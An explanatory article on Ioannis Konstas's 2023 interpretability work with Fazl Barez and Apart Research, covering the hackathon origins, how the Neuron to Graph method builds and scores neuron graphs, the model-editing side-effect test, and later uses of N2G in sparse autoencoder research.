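# Ioannis Konstas's interpretability work with Fazl Barez and Apart Research

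## Konstas, Barez and Apart Research: how two hackathon reports became papers

Ioannis Konstas works on natural language processing at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh. In 2023 he co-authored three papers on inspecting and altering language models with Fazl Barez, Esben Kran and others at Apart Research, an AI safety lab that runs short research competitions called hackathons. The papers developed from two reports that participants wrote over one weekend in November 2022. Two of the papers present Neuron to Graph (N2G), a method for turning a single unit of a language model into a searchable graph of the text that activates it. The third introduces CounterFact+, a test for the side effects of editing a fact in a model.

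A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through layers of simple units called neurons. For each token, a neuron outputs a number called its activation, and it "fires" when this number passes a threshold that researchers have set. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a model's behavior by working out what its internal parts compute. *N2G* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes the field's ultimate aim as breaking a model down into interpretable components and using this to ensure that the model is safe.

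Model editing means changing some of a trained model's weights, the numbers set during training, to alter a particular fact without retraining the whole model. Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* with an edit that moves the Louvre from Paris to Rome. They chose a false fact so that, if the model then places the Louvre in Rome, the edit must be the cause rather than training. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), the technique behind this example, changes one of the model's multilayer perceptron layers, which also contain the neurons that N2G describes.

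### The people

Konstas came to this work from language generation, the branch of natural language processing that produces text. According to Edinburgh Centre for Robotics' *Welcome to Dr Ioannis Konstas*, he took a computer science degree in Greece in 2007 and a master's in artificial intelligence at the University of Edinburgh in 2008. He stayed at Edinburgh for a PhD under Mirella Lapata, with a thesis titled "Joint Models for Concept-to-text Generation". (The Centre dates the degree to 2014; Konstas's own profile, hosted by Heriot-Watt University, gives 2013.) He then did postdoctoral work at Edinburgh and, from 2015 to 2017, at the University of Washington with Luke Zettlemoyer and Yejin Choi. After that he joined Heriot-Watt, where he is now an associate professor. He has generated text from meaning representations and programming code, written systems that produce stories and math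 word problems, and worked on dialogue for robots. An undated profile, Edinburgh Centre for Robotics' *Dr. Ioannis Konstas*, also lists him as head of machine learning at the company Alana AI.

Konstas describes his main research goal as building "Responsible, Safe, and Explainable AI Applications" with natural language processing. He also co-leads a theme on safe and secure AI for robotics at the National Robotarium, a research center that Heriot-Watt shares with the University of Edinburgh. These research aims do not amount to a position on catastrophic risk from AI, the concern that motivates much of Apart's field.

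Barez was much closer to that field. He earned his PhD at the Edinburgh Centre for Robotics, a joint venture of Heriot-Watt and the University of Edinburgh, according to CSER's *Fazl Barez*. An early biography, Foresight Institute's *Fazl Barez*, describes him as a doctoral researcher who was also visiting Oxford, had co-founded an AI safety group in Edinburgh and helped run Apart Research. By about the end of 2023, he listed his positions as research fellow at Oxford and co-director and head of research at Apart. He has since left Apart and leads a lab on technical safety governance at Oxford, according to Oxford Martin School's *Dr Fazl Barez*.

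Kran, of Apart, hosted and judged the hackathon and co-wrote all three papers. Neel Nanda, then an independent interpretability researcher, also judged it and co-wrote both N2G papers. Shay Cohen, of the University of Edinburgh's School of Informatics, joined as a co-author on the longer N2G paper and commented on the model-editing work.

### The hackathon

The event ran from Friday 11 to Sunday 13 November 2022. Teams of one to six people had about 48 hours to choose a question about the inner workings of neural networks, run experiments and write a short report. They could take part online or at sites in London, Paris, Aarhus, Tallinn and Atlanta. Apart supplied starter code, and Nanda opened the weekend with a talk on mechanistic interpretability in transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

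The hackathon drew 147 signups, and about 70 people submitted work. Apart Research's event page, *The Interpretability Hackathon*, gives a count of 25 entries. Participants scored one another's reports on relevance to machine learning safety, which counted double, and on interpretability, novelty, generality and reproducibility. Nanda and Kran then chose the winners and awarded $2,200 in prizes. They published the results four days after the hackathon weekend ended, on 17 November according to GreaterWrong's *alignment jam* listing.

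Two of the four winning reports became papers. Alex Foote, working alone, wrote "Investigating Neuron Behaviour via Dataset Example Pruning and Local Search", which trims text that activates a neuron to the part responsible for the activation. Jason Hoelscher-Obermaier, Julia Persson and Jochem Hölscher wrote "Model editing hazards at the example of ROME", which found that an edited fact could intrude on unrelated sentences. The organizers named Barez among the people they thanked for making the event possible. They did not name Konstas, and his name is on neither report.

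### From reports to papers

In his published feedback, Nanda offered to talk with Foote about developing the method into a more robust and usable tool, and said he hoped the model-editing team would write up its finding publicly.

By April 2023 Foote had turned the trimming method into N2G, with Nanda, Kran, Konstas and Barez as co-authors. Cohen joined them for a longer version in May, *Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), which built graphs for every neuron in a small model and compared the method with simpler ones. Its acknowledgements do not mention the hackathon, so the evidence for a link is the shared author and method. Both the hackathon report and N2G cut activating text down to a short excerpt, then use a second language model (BERT or a smaller version of it) to swap words in and see whether the neuron still fires.

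In the acknowledgements of the model-editing paper, Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues state that they ran first versions of the experiments at Apart's hackathon, and they thank Hölscher for collaborating on them. Hölscher is not an author of the paper, though Kran, Konstas and Barez are. In the report, the hackathon team had proposed a harder test for side effects and guessed that it would expose the problem. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues then built that test and ran it on three models. Their paper appeared in the 2023 Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the peer-reviewed companion to the field's main annual conference.

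| Date | Work | Authors, in published order | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–13 November 2022 | "Investigating Neuron Behaviour via Dataset Example Pruning and Local Search" | Foote | Hackathon report |
| 11–13 November 2022 | "Model editing hazards at the example of ROME" | Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson, Hölscher | Hackathon report |
| April 2023 | Foote and colleagues, *N2G* | Foote, Nanda, Kran, Konstas, Barez | Preprint |
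| May 2023 | Foote and colleagues, *Neuron to Graph* | Foote, Nanda, Kran, Konstas, Cohen, Barez | Preprint |
| 2023 | Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues, *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* | Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson, Kran, Konstas, Barez | Findings of ACL 2023 |

Foote, Hoelscher-Obermaier and Persson all listed Apart Research as their affiliation on the papers. The hackathon's winners had therefore kept working under Apart's name after the weekend, and people with university posts joined them before publication.

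### Was Konstas a supervisor?

Konstas seems to have been the academic supervisor of this work. He had held a university post for years, he joined after the first experiments, and his name comes late in each author list. The April N2G paper and the model-editing paper both list him and Barez at the Edinburgh Centre for Robotics, with Barez also affiliated with Apart and Oxford.

The author order on these three papers is a poor guide to who was advising whom. In machine learning the last place often goes to the senior researcher who oversaw the project, and Barez is last on all three, but the papers also name Barez as a main contributor. Foote and colleagues' April paper marks Foote and Barez as equal contributors, their May paper credits the same two with a "Significant Contribution", and the model-editing paper marks Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and Barez as equal contributors. None of these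 notes describes what Konstas did.

The *Annual Review 2021/2022* (2022) of the EPSRC Centre for Doctoral Training in Robotics and Autonomous Systems lists Konstas as an academic supervisor and Barez as a student in the 2019 cohort. The Edinburgh Centre for Robotics trained its students through this program, which offered them supervision from both universities. A Heriot-Watt academic could therefore well have advised a student with a University of Edinburgh address, as Barez had. But the program had 74 academics, and the review does not match students to supervisors.

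Konstas's other publications are at most slight evidence against the idea. He has published repeatedly with several students from the same program, including Malvina Nikandrou, Georgios Pantazopoulos and Nikolas Vitsakis, over two years or more, while his papers with Barez cluster in 2023. That pattern fits collaboration on particular projects better than long supervision, though it would look much the same if a student had finished and moved to Oxford.

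Konstas's co-authorship is documented, but there is no record that he supervised Barez's doctorate or these projects. An advisory role remains a reasonable guess. Barez's doctoral thesis would ordinarily name its supervisors, so it is the document most likely to show whether Konstas was one. Only the authors could confirm whether he supervised the projects.

### The identifier-swap paper

Konstas and Barez wrote one more paper together that year, with Miceli-Barone and Cohen. It makes a useful comparison because it did not come from the hackathon. *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail* (Miceli-Barone et al., 2023) examined whether language models understand programming code or only imitate its usual patterns.

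The test relies on a feature of the programming language Python that lets a programmer reassign the names of built-in functions. The line `len, print = print, len` swaps two names, so `print` now returns the length of its input and `len` displays its input on the screen. To display the length of `x` after the swap, a programmer must write `len(print(x))`, which looks wrong, because the familiar `print(len(x))` now fails.

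The team collected 559 public code repositories in December 2022 and randomly drew 1,000 functions that each had a written description and used at least two built-in functions. At the top of each example, they swapped the names of two built-in functions. Below the swap they put either the original code, which was now incorrect, or a corrected version with the two names exchanged. They then measured which version each model gave a higher probability.

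Every model in this main experiment preferred the incorrect version every time. In some families, the preference also grew with model size. Among the four original GPT-3 models, which range from 0.35 billion to 175 billion parameters, it grew with each increase in size. Researchers call this inverse scaling, since larger models usually do better. Meta's OPT models followed the same trend less smoothly. For Salesforce's CodeGen models, which had trained on a lot of code, the trend was mostly flat.

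The providers of the chat models did not release the probabilities, so Miceli-Barone and colleagues showed each model both programs and asked which was more likely to be correct. Anthropic's two Claude models chose correctly 10% to 18% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 less than 4% of the time. Random guessing would have been correct about half the time.

The failure is well supported for models from 2022 and early 2023, since it appeared in several companies' systems and in two test formats. The claim about size is weaker because each model family had only a few sizes, which the authors acknowledge limits the statistical evidence for a trend. The results also don't transfer to current models, which are several generations newer. The authors concluded that language models rely on shallow, mostly lexical correlations instead of understanding what code means. That goes beyond what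 they measured, because they compared outputs and didn't examine the models' internal computation. N2G starts with the neurons instead.

Apart contributed to this paper as a funder, giving money for access to OpenAI's models and supporting Antonio Valerio Miceli-Barone personally. No author listed Apart as an affiliation, and Barez listed only the University of Edinburgh. The contribution note again names others, marking Miceli-Barone and Barez as equal contributors. Cohen is the last author on the preprint, but the ACL Anthology, the field's publication archive, puts Konstas last on its *Ioannis Konstas* page, so inferring seniority from the final name gives a different answer depending on the version.

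### Konstas's research since 2023

Most of Konstas's recent work is on other topics. His Heriot-Watt University profile first lists detecting online gender-based violence and using language models to write counterspeech, meaning replies that challenge abuse. In 2025 he co-authored a survey on whether language technology can tackle hate speech in practice, a study of beauty standards in image-generating models, and CROPE, a benchmark that tests whether models that handle both images and text can adapt to culture-specific concepts.

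Konstas writes that he has "more recently" been looking into mechanistically interpreting the reasoning capabilities and knowledge capacity of language models. Some of his published work studies the same questions by testing how models behave. In 2024 he, Houman Mehrafarin and Arash Eshghi altered the facts in reasoning problems to see whether two models were chaining facts together or picking up on cues such as repeated words. In a March 2026 preprint, he, Pantazopoulos, Nikandrou and Alessandro Suglia compare how transformers and two other kinds of architecture retrieve information from their prompts.

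Barez is not a co-author on any of these. The Anthology's *Ioannis Konstas* page lists two papers with him, both from 2023, and none from 2024 or 2025. The recent outputs on the Heriot-Watt profile add no joint work up to March 2026. The Anthology covers computational linguistics, so it would miss a paper published elsewhere, as it does both N2G preprints. Barez's current interests at Oxford still include mechanistic interpretability and automated methods for it, according to the University of Oxford's *Fazl Barez* page.

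## How Neuron to Graph turns a neuron into a searchable graph

To find out what a neuron responds to, researchers usually collect the passages on which it activates most strongly and look for what they have in common. This is slow, because someone has to read passages for each neuron, and even a small language model has thousands. It can also mislead. Foote and colleagues cite earlier research on the language model BERT, in which neurons that followed a consistent pattern in one dataset responded to different concepts in another. Researchers also have no easy way to measure how often their guess about a pattern is right.

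In the hackathon report, Foote trimmed a passage to the shortest string that still activated the neuron to a similar degree. Foote then used BERT, a model that predicts missing words from the text on both sides, to replace each remaining word with likely alternatives. Measuring the neuron again on these variants showed which changes affected its activation.

One neuron in the report, from an eight-layer model, responded to the markup for a figure in a document. Its activation was 2.90 on the string `.](bjc201256f1){#}`, but only 0.04 on a similar string without the opening `.]` and 0.02 on a version with the word `thumb` in place of the code. A reader would struggle to spot those requirements in a full page of text.

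Nanda liked the idea but pointed out a flaw. The model was autoregressive, meaning that it processes each token using only that token and the ones before it, so cutting or replacing words after the token on which the neuron activates can't affect the activation. In Foote's own example, four of the variants differ only in the characters after `bjc201256f1`, and the neuron's activation is 2.90 on all four, as expected if the neuron peaks on that code.

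N2G looks for context only in earlier tokens. *ADAG* (2026), a method for automatically describing a model's components, likewise instructs the describing model not to give any explanation that depends on later words.

### Building the graph

N2G needs a model, the location of one neuron in it, and some passages that strongly activate that neuron. Foote and colleagues took the passages from Neuroscope, Nanda's catalogue of the 20 training passages that activate each neuron most strongly, each 1,024 tokens long. They built each neuron's graph from ten of its passages, chosen at random, and kept the other ten for testing.

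The algorithm first shortens each passage. It finds the pivot token, the one with the highest activation, and measures the neuron's activation on that token alone. Then it adds back the earlier tokens one at a time, nearest first, until the pivot's activation is at least half what it was in the full passage.

For example, an invented neuron might respond to "except" in phrases about groups of people. For simplicity, each word in this example is one token. In a long passage containing "everyone in town except", the neuron's activation on "except" is 5.0. On "except" alone, the activation is 0.5, and adding "town" and then "in" barely raises it. Adding "everyone" raises it to 4.0, above the required 2.5, so N2G keeps these four tokens and discards the rest of the passage.

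Next, N2G works out which of the remaining tokens the neuron needs. It masks each one in turn, replacing it with a blank padding token, and computes:

importance = 1 − (activation with the token masked ÷ original activation)

Here, "original activation" means the activation on the shortened passage. If masking "everyone" reduces it from 4.0 to 0.8, the importance of "everyone" is 0.8. If masking "town" reduces it only to 3.6, the importance of "town" is 0.1. Foote and colleagues found by experiment that a threshold of 0.75 worked well, so N2G would keep "everyone" as necessary context and allow any word in place of "town". Suppose "in" also scores 0.1.

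Ten passages give a narrow view of a neuron, so N2G generates more. It masks each important token again and uses a helper model to predict replacements. N2G runs each new phrase through the original model and keeps it if the pivot's activation is at least half of what it was in the shortened passage. In the example, the cut-off is 2.0, so N2G would keep "nobody in town except" at an activation of 3.0 but drop "shops in town except" at 1.0. Since shortening and substitution can each halve the activation, a phrase can enter the graph with as little as a quarter of the activation in the original passage.

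N2G stores the surviving phrases in a trie, a tree in which sequences share a branch as long as they are identical. A trie of English words would hold "cat" and "car" on one branch that splits at the third letter. N2G's tries hold tokens and run backwards from the pivot. Each unimportant token becomes an "ignore" node, which matches any single token. The two phrases in the example therefore share "except" and two ignore nodes before splitting into "everyone" and "nobody".

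At the end of each path, N2G stores the neuron's activation on that phrase as a fraction of its highest activation in the training data. If that maximum is 5.0, an activation of 4.0 on the path through "everyone" is stored as 0.8, and an activation of 3.0 on the path through "nobody" is stored as 0.6.

### Predicting activations and drawing the graph

N2G can use the finished trie to predict the neuron's activations on new text. For each token, N2G checks whether the token appears at the top of the trie. If it doesn't, N2G predicts zero. If it does, N2G works backwards through the text and follows any branch that matches. When it reaches the end of a path, it has found the context that activates the neuron, and it returns the stored activation.

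The example trie would predict 0.6 on "except" in "nobody at work except", because the ignore nodes match "at" and "work". It would predict zero in "nobody except", because it contains "nobody" only three tokens before "except". It would need another path, built from another example, to cover the shorter phrase.

N2G draws a simpler version of the trie for human readers, removing the ignore nodes and merging identical tokens at the same depth. Activating tokens are red and context tokens are blue, with brighter colors for higher activation or importance, and a bold outline marks the points where a path can end. A polysemantic neuron often appears as several disconnected pieces, one for each thing it responds to.

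The picture is easier to read than the trie, but it looks more general. It omits the ignore nodes, so a reader can't see how far apart the tokens have to be. Merging can also join the first half of one stored path to the second half of another, creating a route that the trie would reject. Foote and colleagues call both the picture and the trie a "neuron graph", but only the trie makes predictions.

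### What changed between the two papers

The method in the May 2023 paper is not quite the one from April.

| Part of the method | April 2023 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Helper model | BERT | DistilBERT, a compact version that runs 60% faster |
| Which substitutes N2G keeps | Those that BERT rates as likely enough | Likely ones that also retain at least half the activation |
| Which tokens start a path | Every token with an activation above half the neuron's maximum | The pivot token only |
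| Prediction when several paths match | The value on the longest path | The highest value on any path |

The last change affects how often a graph predicts that the neuron will fire. Suppose a trie stores 0.8 for one phrase and 0.3 for a longer phrase that contains it. When the longer phrase appears, the April rule returns 0.3 because that value comes from the more specific context, while the May rule returns 0.8. For any given trie, the May rule never predicts a lower value than the April rule, so it should catch some firings that the April rule misses but also produce more false alarms.

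The May paper also inverts the fraction in the importance formula, dividing the original activation by the masked one. In the example, "everyone" would then score 1 − 4.0/0.8, or −4, and "town" would score about −0.1, so the token that most affects the neuron's activation would rank lowest. This is almost certainly a misprint, because the explanation under the formula still describes the April version, in which a large drop in activation means high importance.

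The May paper's appendix contains a second discrepancy. Its pseudocode ends with a search for the combination of tokens that activates the neuron most, a step the main text doesn't describe. Foote and colleagues released their code, which is a safer guide than the paper for rebuilding the method.

### Graphs compared with written descriptions

In 2023, OpenAI approached the same problem by having GPT-4 read passages marked with a neuron's activations and write a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. GPT-4 then predicted the neuron's activation on each token of a text, using the explanation but not the real activations. The explanation's score was usually the correlation between the predicted and real activations (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024, *Automated Interpretability*). OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports scored explanations for all 307,200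 neurons in GPT-2. More than 1,000 scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly.

A written description has the large advantage that it can name a concept. "Days of the week" covers Thursday even if no passage in the sample mentioned it, while a graph would cover Thursday only if the token had appeared in the text used to build it. Researchers have widely adopted and extended OpenAI's approach, according to the survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025).

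Foote and colleagues argue that graphs are useful because software can work with them directly. A researcher looking for neurons that fire on "except" after "everyone" can search all of a model's graphs for "except" as an activating token and "everyone" as a context token. Searching written descriptions is harder, since two descriptions of the same behavior may share no words. Searching the original passages doesn't help much because most of their words have nothing to do with the neuron. Software can also compare two neurons by counting the activating tokens and context tokens their graphs share.

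Both methods allow automatic scoring, but OpenAI's score depends partly on how GPT-4 interprets the explanation, whereas a graph's prediction is a lookup that gives the same result every time. The lookup also takes much less computation. Foote and colleagues built graphs for all 18,432 neurons in a six-layer model in about 48 hours on a single graphics processor, or roughly nine seconds per neuron. OpenAI describes its procedure as "quite compute intensive".

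A prediction method that takes little compute can be run on enough text to expose false positives. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a unit from OpenAI's project that activated at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An explanation that predicted activation on every "stop" still scored highly, because the scoring depended much more on recall than on precision. Checking precision properly with GPT-4 would have been extremely expensive.

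In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 neurons with OpenAI's best explanations, those that had scored at least 0.8. They tested the explanations on new sentences, including some written to contain what each explanation described. Average precision was 0.64 and recall was 0.50, so more than a third of the predicted firings didn't happen and half of the actual firings weren't predicted.

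Part of the difficulty is that ordinary language is ambiguous. Huang and colleagues note that whether "years between 2000 and 2003" includes 2000 and 2003 depends on context. They suggest that a formal language, such as a programming language, might be a better medium for explanations. Like a program, a trie makes an unambiguous prediction for a given text, though the prediction may still be wrong.

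### Where the design breaks down

N2G's main weakness is that its trie matches tokens exactly. A trie that contains "everyone" won't match "everybody" unless one of the passages or substitutions also supplied that word. This does little harm when a neuron responds to a fixed pattern, and Foote and colleagues found that N2G worked better on neurons that track syntax, such as the brackets in an `if` statement, than on neurons that track meaning. A neuron that responds to an abstract idea may fire on hundreds of different words in many contexts, and ten passages can't contain them all. Substitution helps only a little, because changing one token at a time keeps the text close to the original phrases. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, which used a modified N2G because it takes little compute, acknowledges that the method captures only "very simple patterns".

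Foote and colleagues proposed matching tokens by meaning, using embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent tokens. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, later tried a different way of combining structure with concepts. Their descriptions use a small formal language that can specify an exact string ("color"), any form of a word ("colors", "coloring") or any member of a category ("red", "blue"). In their tests, these descriptions were about as accurate as ordinary prose. But software can't look up whether a word belongs to a category the way it looks up a token, so they relied on a language model to judge the matches, which takes more compute and is less predictable than N2G's matching.

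N2G is also limited because it builds each graph only from the 20 passages that activate the neuron most strongly. Foote and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves out weaker activations. If a polysemantic neuron's second meaning doesn't appear in those passages, the graph will omit it. This was less likely than usual in their test model, which used SoLU, an activation function that discourages many neurons in a layer from firing at once and so pushes each toward a single meaning. They expected N2G to capture less in models with more common activation functions.

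Exact matching and missing examples mostly make the graph miss real firings, but the importance threshold can make it predict false ones. If masking a token cuts the activation from 4.0 to 1.6, the token's importance is 0.6. That is below the 0.75 threshold, so N2G turns the token into an ignore node and accepts any word in its place. But the activation has fallen by more than half, which is enough for N2G to reject a substitute in that position. The graph will then predict firings on phrases where the neuron activates only weakly. A lower threshold would prevent this, but it would also tie each path to more specific words and make the graph miss more real firings.

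Even a perfect graph would describe only the text that activates a neuron. OpenAI notes the same limit in its own method and gives the example of a neuron that activates on periods. Such a neuron might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might count sentences. The graph would be the same in either case, and telling the two apart would require an experiment on the rest of the model.

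## How well the graphs predict neurons, and how the method was later used

Foote and colleagues tested each graph on the ten passages they had held back when building it. They divided each activation by the neuron's highest activation in the training data and counted the neuron as firing if the result was above 0.5. They then compared these firings with the ones the graph predicted for the same passages.

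Precision is the share of predicted firings that happen, and recall is the share of actual firings that the graph predicts. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is low if either is low. Foote and colleagues left the other tokens out of these scores. A neuron is silent on most tokens, so a graph that always predicted zero would be right almost everywhere but useless to a researcher.

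The April 2023 paper scored 50 random neurons from each of the model's six layers. The May paper scored all 3,072 in each layer and compared N2G with two simple lookup tables. These are its averages, with the first layer numbered 0:

| Layer | N2G precision | N2G recall | N2G F1 | Token lookup F1 | Five-token-context lookup F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
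| 2 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

N2G had the best F1 in every layer, but it did much better in the early layers than in the later ones. About two-thirds of a typical graph's predicted firings were real in layer 0, compared with less than 40% in layer 5.

The April scores were a little higher than the May scores in most of the six layers, with April's F1 falling from 0.74 to 0.42 across the layers. Precision was higher in April in all six. The May paper's looser prediction rule could explain this, but the April sample was small and other parts of the method also changed, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

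### Precision, recall and the later layers

Both lookup tables use the same ten passages as N2G. The token lookup stores the highest activation the neuron reached on each token and predicts that value wherever the token appears. If the neuron once fired on "except", the table predicts a firing on every "except". The table misses few firings, with recall of 0.89 in layer 0 and 0.81 in layer 5, but its precision falls from 0.45 to 0.20 between those layers.

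The other table stores each token together with the five before it and predicts that the neuron will fire only when all six match. Its precision is 0.97 in layer 0 and 0.86 in layer 5, but its recall is only 0.13 and 0.26. N2G falls between the two tables because it keeps only the context that affected the neuron when masked. It has somewhat lower recall than the token lookup and 1.5 to 2 times the precision.

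Foote and colleagues attribute the decline in later layers to neurons there responding more often to abstract ideas, which N2G captures less well. Early neurons tend to fire on a few specific tokens in narrow contexts. Even the token lookup, which ignores context, has lower recall in later layers, so some of the tokens that make those neurons fire never made them fire in the building passages.

Neurons in later layers also needed much more of the preceding text to activate. Foote and colleagues measured this by removing the earlier tokens from a passage step by step and recording the activation on the pivot token, averaging over 100 neurons per layer. One neuron in layer 4 depended on the phrase "category: reptiles" and on the token "idae" (as in "Gekkonidae", a family of geckos) at varying distances before it.

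Foote and colleagues present this neuron as a success because its graph shows the important tokens without the variable gap. The graph does omit the gap, but the trie would still fail to match the same pattern at a distance it hadn't stored.

The six-token matches became more common in the last layer, which is surprising if late neurons are more abstract. Foote and colleagues suggest that late neurons need longer and more specific contexts. Repeated boilerplate may also contribute, since the table only works when the same six tokens appear in both the building and the test passages. The April paper describes a layer 3 neuron that fires on text about software licensing, which often repeats word for word.

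### What the searches found

With a graph for every neuron, Foote and colleagues could search the whole model for neurons that behave in a particular way. They looked for graphs in which the same token appeared both as an activating token and as context, which would suggest that the neuron responds to repetition. They found many such graphs, including one for a neuron that fired on a wide range of unrelated tokens as long as they belonged to a repeated sequence, such as "ab...ab".

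Foote and colleagues describe the neuron as what appears to be an in-context learning neuron, one that helps the model use earlier parts of a text to predict later ones. Researchers had already found attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, that detect repeated sequences and make the model more likely to continue them. The neuron's graph is consistent with a role in this process, but Foote and colleagues didn't test whether switching the neuron off made the model worse at continuing repeated sequences. A person reading the graph can infer the general rule about repetition, while the prediction algorithm matches only the repeated tokens stored in its trie.

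Foote and colleagues also compared all of the roughly 170 million pairs of neurons and found 60 pairs whose graphs shared more than 90% of their context tokens and more than 90% of their activating tokens. One pair, from layers 1 and 4, had identical graphs. The researchers suggest that the model may spread a concept over several neurons, which lets it represent more concepts than it has neurons (superposition). Alternatively, it may keep spare copies of important concepts because its training randomly switched neurons off (dropout).

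Such a search could be useful for safety. If several neurons contribute to toxic output, disabling one may do little, so a researcher would want to find the others. But matching graphs are only preliminary evidence that two neurons do the same thing. Graphs in layer 4 predict firings with an average precision of 0.39, so two neurons there could have the same graph and still behave differently on much of the text. They could also affect the rest of the model differently.

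A search for programming syntax found neurons that respond to import statements, which load existing code into a program. Two neurons in layer 2 responded to the basic import syntax in Go and Python, and one in layer 4 responded to imports of common Python packages. Foote and colleagues suggest that a later neuron like this one might combine several earlier neurons that each respond to one package. They left this question for future work, along with the broader aim of using the graphs to find circuits, which are groups of components that perform a task together.

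### What the test leaves out

The test passages come from the same list of 20 as the passages used to build the graph, so all of them activate the neuron unusually strongly. In ordinary text the neuron would fire less often, and the graph's precision could be much lower. For example, if a graph makes two correct predictions for every false alarm in the test passages, its precision is 67%. If real firings were ten times rarer in ordinary text but false alarms were just as common, its precision would fall to about 17%. False alarms might also become rarer, but the published scores don't measure this.

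With the 0.5 threshold, an activation at 40% of the neuron's maximum also counts as not firing, though it may still affect the model. The SoLU model was a favorable choice too, and Foote and colleagues expect the difficulty they saw in later layers to grow in larger models. They compared N2G only with lookup tables, so the results don't show whether a graph predicts a neuron better than a written description does. Even perfect scores wouldn't show what a neuron's firing causes.

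### DeepDecipher

Apart soon built a public tool that included the graphs. In *DeepDecipher*, Garde, Kran and Barez (2023) describe a website and programming interface that collect existing information about neurons in 25 language models. Konstas is not an author of the paper. For every model, the site shows the passages that activate each neuron most. It also shows GPT-4's written explanations for two versions of GPT-2, but has N2G graphs only for the six-layer model that Foote and colleagues had used. Garde and colleagues planned to extend the graphs to all 25 models.

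Users can search for a token to find the neurons whose graphs contain it. In the six-layer model, Garde and colleagues found seven neurons for "hello" and none for "hola", which they linked to the English-language training data. Of eight neurons that responded to "apple", five concerned the company, two concerned the fruit, and one was ambiguous. They also found 20 neurons for "love", nine for "happy", five for "sad" and none for "morose", and took these counts as a rough measure of how finely the model distinguishes emotions.

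The "apple" example is the most useful because the graphs show the context that separates the two meanings. The counts are weak evidence. A zero means only that no graph contains that exact token, which could happen because the word is rare, the model splits it into several tokens, or the neurons that respond to it fire more strongly on something else. Garde and colleagues acknowledge that a neuron's top passages may not represent its general behavior and that the tool's usability was "broadly untested". *DeepDecipher* made N2G easier to use but didn't retest the graphs' accuracy.

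### OpenAI and sparse autoencoders

In 2024, OpenAI researchers used a modified N2G to evaluate sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to represent a model's activations using many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope each feature will respond to one thing, even where the model's neurons respond to several.

For each token, the autoencoder takes a list of numbers *x* from inside the model and converts it into a list of feature activations *z*. It then tries to rebuild the original list. OpenAI's version works as follows:

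*z* = TopK(W₁(*x* − *b*))

rebuilt *x* = W₂*z* + *b*

Training adjusts W₁, W₂ and *b* to make the rebuilt list as close as possible to the original. TopK keeps the *k* largest feature activations and sets the rest to zero, so the autoencoder represents each token with only a few features. OpenAI's largest autoencoder had 16 million features and was trained on GPT-4.

A faithful reconstruction doesn't guarantee features that people can understand. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, the OpenAI team therefore used N2G to test whether a simple explanation could predict each feature's activity with both high precision and high recall. They built a graph for each feature from up to 16 randomly chosen activations and measured recall on another 16. Random sampling includes weaker activations, which Foote and colleagues' test had left out. The team also inserted a padding token at the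 start of the text to check whether a feature depended on its position.

In GPT-2 small, N2G generally explained features better when the autoencoder had more features in total and fewer active at once. The team also compared TopK with an older design that keeps every positive activation. Graphs for the TopK features had more than 1.5 times the recall and only slightly lower precision, which the team took as evidence that TopK produces fewer spurious activations.

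They then used the graphs to test how much of the model's performance simple patterns could account for. First, they multiplied each feature's predictions *s* by a constant *c* to bring them as close as possible to the real activations *a*. Minimizing the average of (*a* − *cs*)² gives *c* = E[*sa*] ÷ E[*s*²], where E means the average over a set of training tokens. Next, they replaced the real feature activations with the scaled predictions, rebuilt the model's internal numbers from these, and let GPT-2 small continue its computation.

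The altered model predicted text better than a method that looks only at pairs of adjacent tokens, and larger, sparser autoencoders gave better results. This test goes further than counting correct firings because a graph's mistakes affect the model's output. It still measures the autoencoder and N2G together, so a poor result could come from either.

A high N2G score doesn't always mean a good feature, as the other measures show. Allowing more features to be active at once made the graphs worse, but up to a point it helped the autoencoder recover concepts the researchers expected to find, and it gave individual features more focused effects on the output. Features from GPT-2's early layers had better graphs, while features from later layers did better on the other two measures. N2G also gave misleadingly high scores to one small autoencoder with 512 of its 2,048 features active at a time,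 because a feature that is active on much of the text is easy to predict.

The OpenAI team called N2G "substantially less expressive" than written explanations and wanted a richer method that still took little enough compute to test for precision. They found features in GPT-4 that respond to the same concept in several languages. A graph for such a feature would need separate paths for each language's words. They reported their N2G results for GPT-2 small.

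### Describing neurons and features in 2025 and 2026

Most researchers have since preferred written descriptions. The 2025 survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* covers only descriptions in ordinary language, which excludes N2G, and doesn't cite Foote and colleagues. It lists the F1 measure from OpenAI's autoencoder paper among the ways to evaluate a description. The survey warns that when one language model judges another's explanation, a high score may reflect the judge's own ability to spot patterns. N2G's lookups avoid that problem. The survey mainly recommends more tests of whether a feature has the effect its description implies, and this applies to N2G as much as to written descriptions.

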